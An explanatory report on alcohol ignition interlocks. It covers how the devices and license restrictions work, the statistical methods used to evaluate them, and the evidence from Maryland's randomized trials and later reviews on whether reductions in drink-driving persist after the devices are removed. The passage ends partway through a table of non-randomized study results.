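# Technical restraints on human misuse and what happens when they are removed

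## How alcohol interlocks work and how they are evaluated

An alcohol interlock is a breath-testing device wired to a car's ignition that prevents the engine from starting when the driver has been drinking. Courts and licensing agencies order people caught drink-driving to have one in their car, usually for six months to three years. An installer then takes it out, and the driver can use the car as before.

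Interlocks are one kind of technical restraint on human misuse. Others include speed limiters in vehicles and the controls that AI companies place on the use of their systems. Such restraints can clearly stop people from doing something while they are in place, but it is much less clear what people do after they are removed. Interlocks are useful for studying this because hundreds of thousands of drivers have used one for a known period, and state agencies kept recording their offenses after it was removed.

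### The device

To start the car, the driver blows into a handset. A sensor measures the alcohol in the breath, and a control unit in the engine compartment compares the reading with a limit called the set point. If the reading is too high, or the driver gives no sample, the engine will not start. A failed test of this kind is called a lockout. Blueprints' *Maryland Ignition Interlock License Restriction*, an entry in a registry of evaluated prevention programs, gives the usual set point as .02 grams of alcohol per deciliter; some programs use .025. The usual American legal limit for driving is .08, so a driver well under it can still trigger a lockout.

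After the engine starts, the driver has to give another breath sample every 10 to 15 minutes. This makes it harder to drive drunk after a sober friend has given the first sample, or to start drinking on the road. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) at first wanted drivers to pull over for these repeat tests. One manufacturer objected that drivers take 99% of them with the car moving, and NHTSA left the question to the states in its *Model Specifications for Breath Alcohol Ignition Interlock Devices (BAIIDs)* (2013). *Preventing Driving Under the Influence (DUI)* (Hedin, Raphael and Shem Tov, 2026) describes devices that check who is blowing. Some take a photograph during the test, and others are trained on the driver's voice and require the driver to hum while breathing out.

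A data recorder logs the date, time and result of each test, as well as attempts to start the car without a test, for example by disconnecting the device. The driver returns to the installer at intervals (every 60 days in California) to have the sensor recalibrated, the log downloaded and the device checked for signs of tampering.

A lockout is good evidence of drinking, but not proof. Motor vehicle administrators told NHTSA that some sensors react to substances other than alcohol, causing unwarranted lockouts, so the 2013 specifications include tests with cigarette smoke and acetone.

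### The program around the device

An interlock controls only the car it is installed in, so the state also restricts the driver's license to vehicles that have one. *Effects of administrative ignition interlock license restrictions* (Rauch, Ahlin and colleagues, 2010) describes how this worked in Maryland. The restriction appeared in bold red letters on the front of the license. Drivers had 30 days to install the device or face suspension. Those with no car to put it in could apply for a waiver, but they received the same restricted license.

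An interlock program combines a physical restraint with a legal one. The interlock prevents a drinking driver from starting an equipped car, whether or not the driver accepts the rule, but the license restriction works only if the driver obeys it or the police enforce it. Most evaluations test both restraints together, so their results do not measure the effect of the hardware alone.

The usual alternative to an interlock is to suspend or revoke the license, which IIHS, the US motor insurers' road safety institute, describes as the normal penalty for drink-driving, along with a fine. Suspension bans all driving, sober or not, but more than half of convicted drivers continue to drive while suspended, according to CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's guide to program evaluations. An interlock lets the driver get to work and blocks only driving after drinking.

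The driver normally pays for the interlock. JLARC's *Ignition Interlock Device Compliance and Monitoring* (2026), an audit for the Washington State legislature, reported that a device costs about $2,700 a year and that only 41% of drivers required to install one had done so.

### Scale and legal position

Every US state has some kind of interlock law, but the states differ on whether a first offense triggers the requirement. In 2006 only New Mexico required interlocks for all offenders. The *Ignition Interlock Report* (2026) from the campaign group Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD) now counts 34 states plus Washington, D.C. Hedin and colleagues count 31 plus D.C. The difference is probably Alabama, Missouri and Texas, which get only half credit in MADD's own grading table because their laws cover only some offenders.

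In 37 states, at least some offenders can wait out the interlock period without driving and then get an ordinary license back. In 21 states, at least some can do so without proving that they complied with the order. States are still changing these rules. In April 2026, for instance, Wisconsin enacted a law on compliance-based removal, under which the device comes out only after a set period without violations.

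California is the largest state that does not require interlocks for all offenders. Since 2019 it has required them only after repeat offenses or offenses involving injury. A 2025 law extended that program to the end of 2032 without widening it, according to a California DMV notice (2026). A 2026 bill would have covered first offenders, but LAist's *California lawmakers gut bill to require in-car breathalyzers* (2026) reported in August that a Senate committee had removed the key provision. By October the requirement had failed, though other bills with harsher penalties passed, according to Police1's *Calif. passes bills to harshen DUI penalties* (2026).

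About 146,000 devices were in use in the United States in August 2008. By August 2016 there were 337,030, according to a survey cited in MADD's *In-car Devices Used by 337,000 Drunk Driving Offenders in 2016* (2017). MADD also collected lockout counts for 2025 from the major vendors, which reported 2,656,155 blocked starts at .02 or above, including 336,883 at .08 or above. About seven in eight blocked starts therefore involved drivers below the usual legal limit. MADD describes the higher readings as drunk drives prevented, which seems too generous because one person may blow several times in an evening, and some would have decided not to drive or taken another car.

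European programs are far smaller, and more of them rely on volunteers. The table shows their status in late 2020, according to the European Transport Safety Council's *Alcohol Interlocks in Europe* (2020), which an interlock manufacturer helped fund. European law measures alcohol in grams per liter, so 1.2 g/l is .12 in American terms.

| Country | Who takes part | Length | Drivers or devices |
|---|---|---|---|
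| Austria | Volunteers who have served half of a suspension | Not stated | 150–200 installations a year |
| Belgium | Judges must order it for repeat offenders at 1.2 g/l or above, and in most cases for first offenders at 1.8 g/l | 1–3 years | 757 |
| Denmark | Volunteers during suspension; mandatory for serious or repeat offenders afterwards | 3 years in place of a 3-year suspension (voluntary program) | About 450 |
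| Finland | Volunteers who apply to the police | Median 16–18 months | About 1,000 |
| France | Prefects can impose it above 0.8 g/l instead of suspension | Up to 1 year, longer if a judge extends it | About 1,500 installed in nine months |
| Sweden | Volunteers | 1 or 2 years | About 3,000 |

Several of these countries also restrict alcohol-dependent drivers' access to interlock programs. Belgian judges ban them from driving instead, and Sweden admits them only if they first meet medical conditions such as six months of proven sobriety. A low reoffending rate in such a program is therefore partly due to how participants were selected.

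### A restraint with a start and an end

Interlock orders have a start date and usually an end date, and the licensing agency keeps driving records from before, during and after the order. This makes interlocks easier to study than most restraints on behavior, which are either never removed or removed without anyone tracking people afterward.

Beck, Rauch and colleagues (1999), in *Effects of Ignition Interlock License Restrictions on Drivers With Multiple Alcohol Offenses*, used this approach in the first randomized trial of an interlock program, in Maryland. They counted violations during the 365-day restriction and the 365 days after it, when drivers could have the device removed. Rauch and colleagues ran a second Maryland trial with two years of restriction and two years of follow-up.

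The end date is less clear in practice than in law. A few drivers in the first trial still had the device long after they could have removed it, and others never installed one and stayed suspended. In Washington State, the requirement never expires for a driver who doesn't install the device. Evaluators therefore usually treat the end of the legal restriction, which is the same for everyone, as the end of the restraint, and accept that some cars had no device before then or still had one afterward.

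In both Maryland trials, the control drivers also had their licenses back, but they were banned from driving after drinking any alcohol, and most reported regularly to a probation monitor. Because the trials compared interlocks with supervision by a person, they cannot show how an interlock compares with no restraint.

Where random assignment is impossible, researchers look for a change in the law that affects some drivers and not others. Hedin and colleagues used California's 2019 law, which tightened the interlock requirement in 54 counties just as an older and stricter pilot program expired in the other four. They compared how reoffending changed in the two groups of counties. This design is weaker than a randomized trial because something else may also have changed in those four counties, but it covers ordinary drivers under routine administration.

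### The measures

Recidivism here means a new recorded drink-driving offense by someone already caught once. The recidivism rate is the share of a group that has such an offense within a given period. If 30 of 1,000 interlock drivers reoffend in a year, the rate is 3%.

The relative risk is the interlock group's reoffense rate divided by the control group's. If 30 of 1,000 interlock drivers and 60 of 1,000 control drivers reoffend, the rates are 3% and 6%, the relative risk is 3 ÷ 6 = 0.5, and the interlock group's risk is 50% lower. A relative risk of 1 means no difference. Relative risk does not measure how common the offense is, since rates of 3 in 1,000 and 6 in 1,000 also produce 0.5.

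A hazard ratio is similar but accounts for time. The hazard is the rate at which people who have not yet reoffended do so at a given moment. If 4 in every 1,000 such drivers in the interlock group reoffend each month, against 8 in every 1,000 controls, the hazard ratio is 0.5. Researchers prefer this measure for long studies because it can include people who die or move away, up to the date they leave. The ratio can also compare the control group with the interlock group. Rauch and colleagues report a hazard ratio of 1.57 for the control group during the restriction, equivalent to 1 ÷ 1.57 = 0.64 for the interlock group, or a 36% reduction.

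A confidence interval shows how far chance could have moved an estimate. A 95% interval comes from a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repeated studies. In the first year of the first Maryland trial, the relative risk was 0.36, with an interval of 0.21 to 0.63. The whole range is below 1, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference, but the true reduction could have been anywhere from about 37% to 79%.

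Intention-to-treat means analyzing people by the group they were assigned to, whether or not they complied. Beck and colleagues assigned 698 drivers to the interlock program and counted all of them as interlock drivers, though 57% installed the device. This tends to make the device look less effective than it is. Suppose 600 of 1,000 assigned drivers install an interlock, which halves their offending, and the other 400 offend as before. If both sets of drivers started with the same risk, the analysis will show a 30% reduction.

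People who accept an interlock are not typical offenders. *Court Procedures for Handling Intoxicated Drivers*, a 2001 review, reported that fewer than 10% of offenders chose an interlock over suspension. In Finland, 5.7% of participants reoffended during or after the program, compared with a usual rate of 30%, but these participants had applied to join and had seen a health professional. Nobody can tell from those two figures how much of the difference the interlock caused.

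Random assignment solves this problem only at the start. For the second year, Beck and colleagues counted offenses only among drivers with no violation in the first, which excluded 46 drivers from the control group but only 17 from the interlock group. The interlock group therefore entered its unrestrained year with somewhat more of its high-risk drivers still in the count, which biases the comparison slightly against the interlock.

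### Arrests as a proxy

Nearly all of these figures rest on police and court records, and most drink-driving never appears in those records. Beck and colleagues cite estimates that a person would have to drive drunk at least 200 times to be arrested once. If the chance of arrest is 1 in 200 per trip, someone who drives drunk once a week has a 1 − (199/200)^52 chance of at least one arrest in a year, or about 23%. At least three in four such drivers would finish the year without an arrest and count as successes.

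Absolute recidivism rates are therefore nearly useless for measuring how much drink-driving occurs. Comparisons between groups are more reliable. If an interlock cut that weekly driver's drunk trips from 52 to 26, the chance of an arrest would fall from 23% to about 12%. That is a relative risk of 0.53, close to the true ratio of 0.5.

This works only if the chance of arrest per drunk trip is the same in both groups, and it may not be. Beck and colleagues suggest that restricted drivers may cover fewer miles and drive more conservatively, which would give the police less reason to stop them. A restriction printed in red letters on the license could make arrest more likely once an officer sees it. The size of either effect is unknown.

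Because arrests are rare, the results are also imprecise. In the first Maryland trial, only 63 of the 1,387 drivers had a violation in the first year. A study with so few violations can detect a large effect but easily miss a modest one, so a finding of "no significant difference" after interlocks are removed is weak evidence that drivers fully returned to their earlier behavior. Violations in Maryland could also take up to 1.75 years to reach a driver's file, and Rauch and colleagues waited until about six years after the last driver enrolled to run their analysis.

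The interlock's data recorder is far more sensitive than arrest or crash records because it registers every failed attempt to start the car. But it is removed with the interlock, so researchers cannot use it to compare periods with and without the device. For that comparison, they rely on arrests, crash records and interviews with drivers about their drinking.

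## The difference between suppressing a behavior and changing it

A driver with no new arrests during an ignition interlock order may have stopped trying to drive drunk, or the device may have blocked every attempt. The driving record looks the same in both cases until the installer removes the device.

### Suppression and carry-over

Suppression is a reduction in a behavior that lasts only while the restraint is in place. Carry-over is a reduction that continues after the restraint is removed. Both are measured against what the same people would have done without the restraint, which may differ from what they did before it. In the first Maryland trial, the violation rate among control drivers, who had no interlock, fell from 6.7% in the first year to 2.6% in the second. Anyone who compared interlock drivers only with their own past would attribute a drop like this to the device.

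Nobody can observe what restrained drivers would otherwise have done. As de Figueiredo (2016) points out in *Throw Away the Key or Throw Away the Jail*, a study of drink-driving penalties in Arkansas, this alternative is hard even to specify. Researchers therefore use a comparison group as a stand-in, which makes it possible to put a number on carry-over:

carry-over share = reduction after removal ÷ reduction during restraint

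If drivers with ignition interlocks offend 60% less than comparison drivers during the restriction and 30% less afterward, the share of the reduction that persists is 0.5. A share of 0 would mean that the interlock only suppressed offending while the restriction was in place, and a share of 1 would mean that the full reduction lasted after it ended.

The share can change over time, so any figure for it should state the follow-up period. Education researchers use the term fade-out for an effect that declines after a program ends. The Association for Psychological Science's *What Makes Educational Interventions Stick* describes a remedial reading course in Florida that raised middle-school students' scores in the year they took it. Two years later, the students scored no better than their original results predicted. A follow-up after only six months might have found carry-over.

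### How a restraint can reduce a behavior

Incapacitation means preventing an act by removing the opportunity, whatever the person wants. Many criminologists use the word only for prison. De Figueiredo argues for a continuum that also includes electronic monitoring, license suspension and interlocks, and notes that even prison doesn't incapacitate completely, since inmates have run gangs and phone scams from their cells. An interlock is far narrower than the others because it blocks one act in one car. If an interlock only incapacitates, drink-driving in that car should fall the day the device is installed and return the day it is removed.

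**Specific deterrence** means that a person who has been punished avoids reoffending because they expect to be punished again. It adds little in a car fitted with an interlock, which would not start for a drunk driver anyway, but it should reduce drink-driving in other cars. After the interlock is removed, that reduction should last as long as the driver still expects punishment. Each drunk trip that ends without an arrest gives the driver reason to think punishment is less likely.

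**Habit or conditioning** works through repetition. A driver who arranges a lift home every Friday for a year may keep doing it without thinking, and Rauch and colleagues suggest that repeated lockouts may condition drivers not to try. If so, lockouts should become rarer over the months, and a longer restriction should have more effect after it ends than a short one.

Habits may be a weak basis for carry-over, though. The review *Habit and persistence* found surprisingly little evidence that habits are permanent, and found that they depend more on context than deliberate actions do. Removing the handset changes the context. *Aversive control versus stimulus control by punishment* (Shahan, Sutton and colleagues, 2023) discusses a 1944 experiment in which Estes shocked animals for a response that no longer earned a reward. The animals stopped responding sooner, but responded more again once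 the shocks ended. One later interpretation is that the shock had come to signal that no reward was available. In the same way, a driver might learn that drinking prevents a car from starting only if the car has a handset.

Most people would say a driver has changed if their motives or their drinking have changed. Someone who has come to think drink-driving is wrong, or who now drinks less, should trigger few lockouts, offend less in any car, and continue that way with no device and no threat.

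A theory from social psychology predicts that restraints will rarely produce this last kind of change. *Interests, Relationships, Identities* (Kelman, 2005) distinguishes compliance, where people go along to gain a reward or avoid a punishment, from internalization, where they accept an idea because it fits their own values. (Identification, where people go along to maintain a relationship, lies between the two.) Compliance lasts only under surveillance, and it is the likely result when influence works by limiting choice, as an interlock does without offering reasons.

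Kelman tested the theory by playing taped interviews about school desegregation to Black college freshmen. When the speaker appeared to control rewards and punishments, the students' opinions shifted only on the questionnaire they filled out under the speaker's surveillance. When the speaker appeared credible, their opinions also shifted in private. In an earlier experiment, seventh-graders wrote essays about comic books. Those under strong pressure to endorse a particular view conformed more in their essays than those with a freer choice, but changed their own opinions less. Both experiments measured opinions after a single message, so they are weak evidence about a device that people use several times a day for a year or more, usually alongside compulsory alcohol treatment.

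*Persistence* (Frey and Rogers, 2014) lists four ways the effects of a program can outlast it: habits, changed thinking, changes in the future effort or expense of a behavior, and reinforcement from outside. The last two don't require any change in the driver's character. For example, a driver might move within walking distance of a bar during the restriction, or a spouse might get used to asking for the car keys.

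| Route | While the device is in place | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| Incapacitation | Immediate fall, in the equipped car only | Immediate return to the comparison rate |
| Specific deterrence | Fall in other cars too | Fall lasts while the driver expects punishment |
| Habit or conditioning | Lockouts decline with practice | Fall lasts, but may weaken in the changed context |
| Changed motive or less drinking | Few lockouts, and a fall in every car | Fall lasts with no device or threat |

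Several routes can operate at once. If the effect carries over after the restraint is removed, incapacitation cannot be the whole explanation. Three other routes remain possible, and arrest records alone are not enough to tell them apart.

### The removal test and its four results

The removal test compares people who had a restraint with people who did not, after the restraint is removed. The groups must be alike at the start, and the comparison group must be free to offend during that later period. Rauch and colleagues note that some earlier interlock studies used comparison drivers whose licenses were still suspended. Suspended drivers may drive less often or more carefully, which would make the former interlock drivers look worse.

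In an invented example, 1,000 drivers have a one-year interlock restriction and 1,000 comparison drivers have no restraint. The comparison group commits 60 recorded offenses every year. The interlock group commits 20 in the restricted year, two-thirds fewer. The table shows four possible outcomes for the interlock group in the second year.

| Result | Interlock group's offenses in year 2 | Relative risk in year 2 | Carry-over share | Two-year total, against 120 |
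|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return to the comparison rate | 60 | 1.00 | 0 | 80 |
| Rebound above it | 80 | 1.33 | Below 0 | 100 |
| Partial carry-over | 40 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 60 |
| Full carry-over | 20 | 0.33 | 1 | 40 |

In the first row, the interlock prevented 40 offenses without changing anyone. Those offenses stay prevented after it is removed. If both groups go on committing 60 a year, the totals are 300 and 260 after five years and 600 and 560 after ten, so the gap is still 40. At 200 or more drunk trips per arrest, those 40 offenses represent at least 8,000 trips.

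The percentage reduction shrinks from 67% after one year to 33% after two, 13% after five and 7% after ten. If a long study reports only a relative risk, the benefit will therefore seem to disappear, although the number of prevented offenses has not changed.

Only a rebound, meaning an offense rate above the comparison rate, can cancel the benefit. In the second row, the former interlock drivers commit 20 more offenses a year than the comparison drivers, so two such years would cancel the benefit. Some researchers use the word more loosely. Hedin and colleagues, for example, apply it to drinking that rose after the interlock was removed but stayed below its level before the arrest.

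There are clearer cases of rebound in medicine. Children in areas with a lot of malaria build immunity through repeated infection, so a drug that prevents infection can leave them more vulnerable after they stop taking it. *Resurgent and delayed malaria* (Greenwood, Zongo and colleagues, 2022) reports that children in a trial in Burkina Faso had 12% more cases than the comparison group in the year after preventive treatment ended. That increase was far smaller than the reduction during treatment.

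A Tanzanian trial in infants had worse results. By age four, the treated children had had slightly more episodes of uncomplicated malaria in total than the untreated children, though fewer episodes of severe malaria. The review *Advances in population-based interventions to control falciparum malaria* concludes that the harm from rebound has so far always been smaller than the benefit, but in the Tanzanian trial that was true only of severe malaria.

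Some drivers in the comparison group, who have no interlock, are arrested for drunk driving in the first year and may learn from it. A driver whose interlock kept the car from starting doesn't have that experience.

On average, part of the effect of alcohol interlocks may last after they are removed. WSIPP, a public policy research institute in Washington State, pooled studies of repeat offenders and found that the effect was 38% smaller after removal, which suggests that about 60% of it carried over. This average is not typical of individual studies, since all evaluations but one found that the benefit did not last beyond removal, according to *Enhancing the Use of Vehicle Alcohol Interlocks With Emerging Technology*.

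The result can also depend on which behavior the researcher counts. De Figueiredo used nearly 200,000 alcohol tests from Arkansas traffic stops, mainly to compare drivers just under the legal limit with those at or just over it. He also studied a law that lengthened license suspensions, encouraged interlocks and made offenders attend panels of drink-driving victims. Recidivism and crashes both fell during the suspension. The effect on recidivism ended soon afterward, but crashes stayed lower.

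De Figueiredo concludes that these penalties work mainly through incapacitation. This conclusion fits the recidivism results better than the crash results, since incapacitation alone cannot explain fewer crashes after drivers get their licenses back. The law also changed several things at once, so the study cannot show how much of either effect came from interlocks.

### Hard cases

A driver with an interlock might drink as much as before but start taking taxis. Beck and colleagues describe the interlock as a way to control the combination of drinking and driving, not either one separately. By that standard, the program has fully succeeded with this driver. If the driver keeps taking taxis after the interlock is removed, the reduction in drink-driving has lasted, even though the drinking has not changed. That reduction may be fragile, because it depends on the driver having the fare and on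 a taxi being available at closing time.

Another driver stays sober at the wheel only for fear of getting the interlock back. This also counts as carry-over, through specific deterrence, because the definitions here concern the device, which has been removed. Kelman would probably call it compliance, and one could reasonably object that the threat still restrains the driver. Repealing the interlock law would be a separate removal with its own test. The comparison drivers are also subject to that law, so the removal test can detect only the extra fear that comes from having had an interlock, not the fear all the drivers share.

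Neither "suppressed" nor "changed" applies to the behavior of a driver whose interlock is never removed. The fall in drink-driving is real, but there is no period after removal in which to see whether it lasts. Beck and colleagues suggest that some chronic offenders may need the restriction indefinitely. As long as such drivers use only the equipped car, a change in their attitude would make little difference to other road users. The device's log gives some evidence of whether their attitude has changed, since a driver who still triggers lockouts every weekend after five years has not changed much.

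### How the removal test can mislead

The test is least reliable when researchers count only drivers who have not yet reoffended, as in the second year of the first Maryland trial, because more high-risk drivers are then left in the interlock group.

The invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose each group of 1,000 drivers includes 100 with a 42% chance of arrest in a year and 900 with a 2% chance. In the comparison group, 42 + 18 = 60 drivers are arrested in the first year, as before. The interlock cuts everyone's risk by two-thirds, so only 14 + 6 = 20 are arrested in that group. In the second year the device is gone and every driver returns to their original risk, meaning the interlock only suppressed the behavior.

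| Drivers with no arrest in year 1 | Comparison group | Interlock group |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk drivers left | 58 | 86 |
| Low-risk drivers left | 882 | 894 |
| Arrested in year 2 | 42 | 54 |
| Rate in year 2 | 4.5% | 5.5% |

The relative risk is 1.23, which looks like a rebound, although no driver became more likely to offend. The same distortion can hide an effect that lasts after the interlock is removed. If the interlock had permanently reduced everyone's risk by 19%, the two rates would be equal and it would appear to have had no lasting effect.

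Statisticians call this depletion of susceptibles, and it occurs even in randomized trials. *The built-in selection bias of hazard ratios formalized using structural causal models* (Post, van den Heuvel and Putter, 2024) points out that this depletion alone can change the hazard ratio from one period to the next.

The size of the distortion depends on how much people's risks differ. *How hazard ratios can mislead and why it matters in practice* (Dumas and Stensrud, 2025) describes a hypothetical cancer trial in which a drug halves every patient's hazard every year, and some patients have three times the risk of others. By the fifth year, the hazard ratio among the survivors has risen only from 0.50 to about 0.51. The distortion is much larger in the example above, where the drivers' risks differ by a factor of 21.

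One remedy is to calculate the later rates from all drivers, including those with a violation during the restriction, as Rauch and colleagues did for the 1,927 drivers in the second Maryland trial. A smaller problem remains, because an arrest can bring a new suspension or more treatment. More control drivers had been arrested, so these consequences may have lowered the control group's later rate.

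Dumas and Stensrud recommend comparing cumulative risk from the start of the trial, which avoids the selection problem. For recidivism, the result then depends on whether the researcher counts offenders or offenses. In the example, 102 comparison drivers and 74 interlock drivers have at least one arrest after two years, a gap of 28, down from 40 after one year. The gap narrows because each driver counts only once, so the high-risk interlock drivers gradually catch up. Total offenses, the better measure of harm, are 120 and 80 after two years, still 40 apart.

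People also get older, complete treatment or settle down during a study, so the comparison rate falls without any restraint. Depletion alone is unlikely to explain the drop from 6.7% to 2.6% among the Maryland control drivers. Even if a small group carried all the risk, each driver in it would need a 63% chance of arrest in a year to produce that drop. At one arrest per 200 drunk trips, that means driving drunk about four times a week. Treatment, supervision or the passage of time probably accounts for much of the drop. Beck and colleagues suggest that the first year of a restricted license may be a high-risk period for chronic offenders. If so, an interlock that only suppresses drink-driving is still useful, because it covers the year when drivers are most likely to offend.

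A falling violation rate in the comparison group also makes a difference between the groups harder to detect. Beck and colleagues' second-year comparison rests on 24 violations in the interlock group and 17 in the control group. Of the 24 interlock-group drivers with violations, only 12 had removed a device. Nine had signed a waiver, two still had the interlock in their cars, and the status of one was unknown. For drivers who had never installed an interlock, the end of the restriction changed only the wording on their license.

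Supervising the Maryland control drivers can also distort the carry-over share. If supervision reduced their drink-driving, the measured reduction during the restriction is too small. Dividing by that reduction then makes the share too large, unless the benefits of supervision also lasted.

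## Drink-driving during and after the interlock

In most evaluations, drivers commit between a third and four-fifths fewer repeat offenses while they are under an ignition interlock restriction. After the restriction ends, most evaluations find little or no difference between these drivers and a comparison group. The main exception is the second of the two randomized trials in Maryland, which is stronger evidence than most of the other studies.

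### The first Maryland trial

The drivers in the trial by Beck and colleagues had an average of 3.6 earlier alcohol violations. All had asked for their licenses back, and a board of physicians had judged them recovered enough to drive, so they were probably the more cooperative members of a high-risk population. Maryland assigned 698 of them to a one-year interlock restriction and 689 to its usual program. Both groups had to attend any treatment the board or the courts required, so the interlock group got no extra treatment.

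In the first year, 17 interlock drivers (2.4%) and 46 control drivers (6.7%) committed an alcohol violation, a difference of 29. In the second year, after the restriction ended, 24 of the remaining 681 interlock drivers (3.5%) and 17 of the remaining 643 control drivers (2.6%) committed one, so the interlock group had 7 more violators. Over both years, 41 interlock drivers (5.9%) and 63 control drivers (9.1%) had a violation, a relative risk of 0.64 (interval 0.44 to 0.94). The interlock group therefore had 22 fewer violators by the end of the study, which is about three-quarters of the first-year benefit.

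The 7 extra violators are weak evidence of a rebound. *Effectiveness of Ignition Interlocks for Preventing Alcohol-Impaired Driving and Alcohol-Related Crashes* (Elder, Voas and colleagues, 2011) puts the relative risk in the second year at 1.33, with an interval of 0.72 to 2.46. That range includes both a fall of about a quarter and a doubling. Beck and colleagues concluded only that they had no evidence of a benefit in the second year, and the data don't support a stronger conclusion.

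The rise in the interlock drivers' rate could be due to chance, so the second-year result depends heavily on the drop in the control group's rate. If the control group's rate had stayed at 6.7% a year, the interlock group's 3.5% would have looked like a lasting reduction of almost 50%.

It is also unclear how much of the first-year benefit came from the device. Only 63% of the interlock group ever had one, and many of these drivers waited months to install it. Use peaked in the sixth month, when about 52% of the group had an interlock. If everyone in the group had started with the same risk, the device could have reduced offenses by at most about 52%, even if it had prevented every offense while installed. The measured reduction was 64%. The interval around that figure includes 52%, but the interlocks did not prevent every offense, since 10 of the 17 first-year violators had had one installed.

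The restricted license may account for some of the rest. About 200 drivers had a waiver instead of a device for some or all of the year. Two drivers with waivers had a violation in the first year and nine had one in the second, when they were free to drive an ordinary car. With numbers this small, the rise may also be due to chance.

A smaller part of the benefit may have come from delays in licensing. Within a year, 81% of the interlock group had a license, compared with 87% of the control group. A gap of six points between groups of nearly 700 is unlikely to be chance, though Beck and colleagues describe it as not significant. Some interlock drivers may have driven less as a result, but the gap is too small to explain much of a 64% reduction. Lacking a license also did not stop everyone, since six of the 17 violators in the interlock group and 13 of the 46 in the control group had no license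 at the time.

### The second Maryland trial

Rauch and colleagues designed the second trial partly to test whether a longer restriction would have a more lasting effect. Maryland enrolled 1,927 drivers in 2000 and 2001, assigning 944 to a two-year interlock restriction and 983 to the usual supervision. The drivers averaged 3.3 earlier violations.

The table compares the two trials. The first trial counted drivers with a violation, while the second counted violations, so a driver could be counted more than once. The ratios for the second trial are hazard ratios, inverted so that a figure below 1 favors the interlock group.

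| | First trial (1 year + 1 year) | Second trial (2 years + 2 years) |
|---|---|---|
| Interlock group, during | 17 (2.4 per 100 drivers) | 66 (7.0 per 100) |
| Control group, during | 46 (6.7 per 100) | 99 (10.1 per 100) |
| Ratio during | 0.36 (0.21–0.63) | 0.64 (0.47–0.87) |
| Interlock group, after | 24 (3.5 per 100) | 78 (8.3 per 100) |
| Control group, after | 17 (2.6 per 100) | 110 (11.2 per 100) |
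| Ratio after | 1.33 (0.72–2.46) | 0.74 (0.56–0.98) |
| Ratio for the whole study | 0.64 (0.44–0.94) | 0.68 (0.55–0.85) |

The interlock group's hazard was 36% lower during the restriction, 26% lower in the two years afterward (p = .038) and 32% lower over the full four years. Summaries of the trial sometimes wrongly give 32% as the reduction after the restriction. The mistake is easy to make because the paper's main table labels two of its three columns "4-year study period", including the one for the two years after the restriction.

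By the measure defined earlier, the carry-over share is 26 ÷ 36, or about 0.7. The share is higher when calculated from numbers of violations. If the two groups had been the same size, the interlock group would have had about 29 fewer violations than the other group during the legal restriction and 28 fewer after it, so nearly half of the program's total benefit came after the restriction ended.

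The overall reductions in the two trials were similar, at 36% and 32%, but their timing differed. In the first trial, the whole benefit came during the restriction, and the interlock group's advantage then shrank somewhat. In the second, the benefit during the restriction was much smaller, but it mostly persisted afterwards.

### Explaining the second trial's result

In the first trial, Maryland's licensing staff watched the interlock drivers closely and suspended those who broke the rules or sent them back to the medical board. By the second trial, the staff had changed completely, and Rauch and colleagues report "practically no monitoring or enforcement". Drivers who disconnected the device, refused tests on the road or repeatedly blew above the legal limit faced no penalty. At the end of the two years, the agency sent them a letter of congratulation and restored their full licenses.

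Rauch and colleagues think this is the main reason the second program reduced drink-driving less than the first. Among drivers who installed an interlock, the risk of a violation during the restriction was 0.49 times the control group's, compared with 0.38 in the first trial. Drivers who never complied made up 22% of the interlock group, up from 14%, and their risk was 31% above the control group's.

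Weak enforcement could explain the smaller reduction during the restriction, but it makes the carry-over harder to explain, because a program that drivers could ignore would presumably have less effect on their later behavior.

Rauch and colleagues suggest that two years of failed breath tests may have conditioned drivers in a way that one year did not. This explanation has some appeal because length was the only planned difference between the trials. An interlock also locks drivers out without an official to enforce it, so it could train them even in a badly run program. But drivers who disconnected the device avoided that training, and about a third of the group never had one. If only drivers who had an interlock for some or all of the period changed, their later offending would have to be nearly 40% lower to produce a 26% reduction in the whole group, which would mean that most of the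 device's effect lasted after it was removed.

One test would be whether the later reduction occurred only among drivers who had installed an interlock. Rauch and colleagues left this comparison to later work, and it would be imperfect because the drivers chose whether to install the device.

Specific deterrence fits the results less well. On this explanation, drivers may have stayed sober at the wheel because two years with an interlock was expensive and annoying and they didn't want another one. The first trial's drivers faced real penalties for breaking the rules, so they should have shown at least as much carry-over as the second trial's drivers, but they showed none. The second trial's drivers had learned that the agency did not react even to blatant violations. Deterrence could still explain the result if the length of a punishment matters more than how strictly officials apply it,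 but I know of no interlock evidence for that.

Another possibility is that the control drivers offended more once they stopped reporting to a probation monitor, which would have made the former interlock drivers look better by comparison. The counts give little support to this idea, since violations rose by 11 in the control group and by 12 in the interlock group.

Chance is harder to rule out. The 95% interval for the later reduction runs from 2% to 44%, so the true effect could be close to zero. But Rauch and colleagues had set out to test for carry-over, so they did not pick this result out of many, and a simple unadjusted calculation gives almost the same ratio.

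The difference between the two trials may be due to chance. The second trial's later ratio of 0.74 lies inside the first trial's interval of 0.72 to 2.46. If the true effect after the restriction were the same in both, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 9% of the time. Combining the two estimates, with more weight on the more precise one, gives a ratio of about 0.82 and an interval of roughly 0.63 to 1.06. The best guess from the randomized evidence is therefore a lasting reduction of a little under 20%, but no lasting effect is also plausible.

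The same caution applies to the gap between the trials during the restriction. Chance alone would produce a difference as large as that between 0.36 and 0.64 about 7% of the time. Lax enforcement is a sensible explanation, but the true difference may be smaller than the one observed.

### The reviews and the non-randomized studies

The usual view that interlocks work only until removal comes largely from two reviews that predate the second trial's results. Cochrane's *Alcohol ignition interlocks may stop repeat drink driving offences* (2004) covered the first Maryland trial and ten non-randomized controlled studies. It found that both first-time and repeat offenders tended to reoffend less while the interlock was installed, but it found no evidence of any effect after removal. It also rated most of the studies as low quality and called for more randomized trials.

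Elder and colleagues carried out the second review for the Community Guide, a US series of reviews on public health programs. Their search ran to the end of 2007 and added four studies to Cochrane's eleven. Among the Cochrane studies that compared drivers with and without a device, the median relative risk was 0.25 during the interlock period (the middle half of the results ran from 0.18 to 0.46) and 0.93 after it (0.67 to 1.36). Elder and colleagues concluded that going through an interlock program does not generally change people's tendency to drink and drive.

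The studies' results differed, although their median of 0.93 is close to no effect. The table gives the individual results from the review, except those for Maryland and New Mexico.

| Program | Offenders | Interlock period | Ratio during | Ratio after (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon | Repeat | 6 months | 0.60 | 0.94 (0.73–1.20) |
| North Carolina | Repeat | 24 months | 0.38 | 1.07 (0.53–2.18) |
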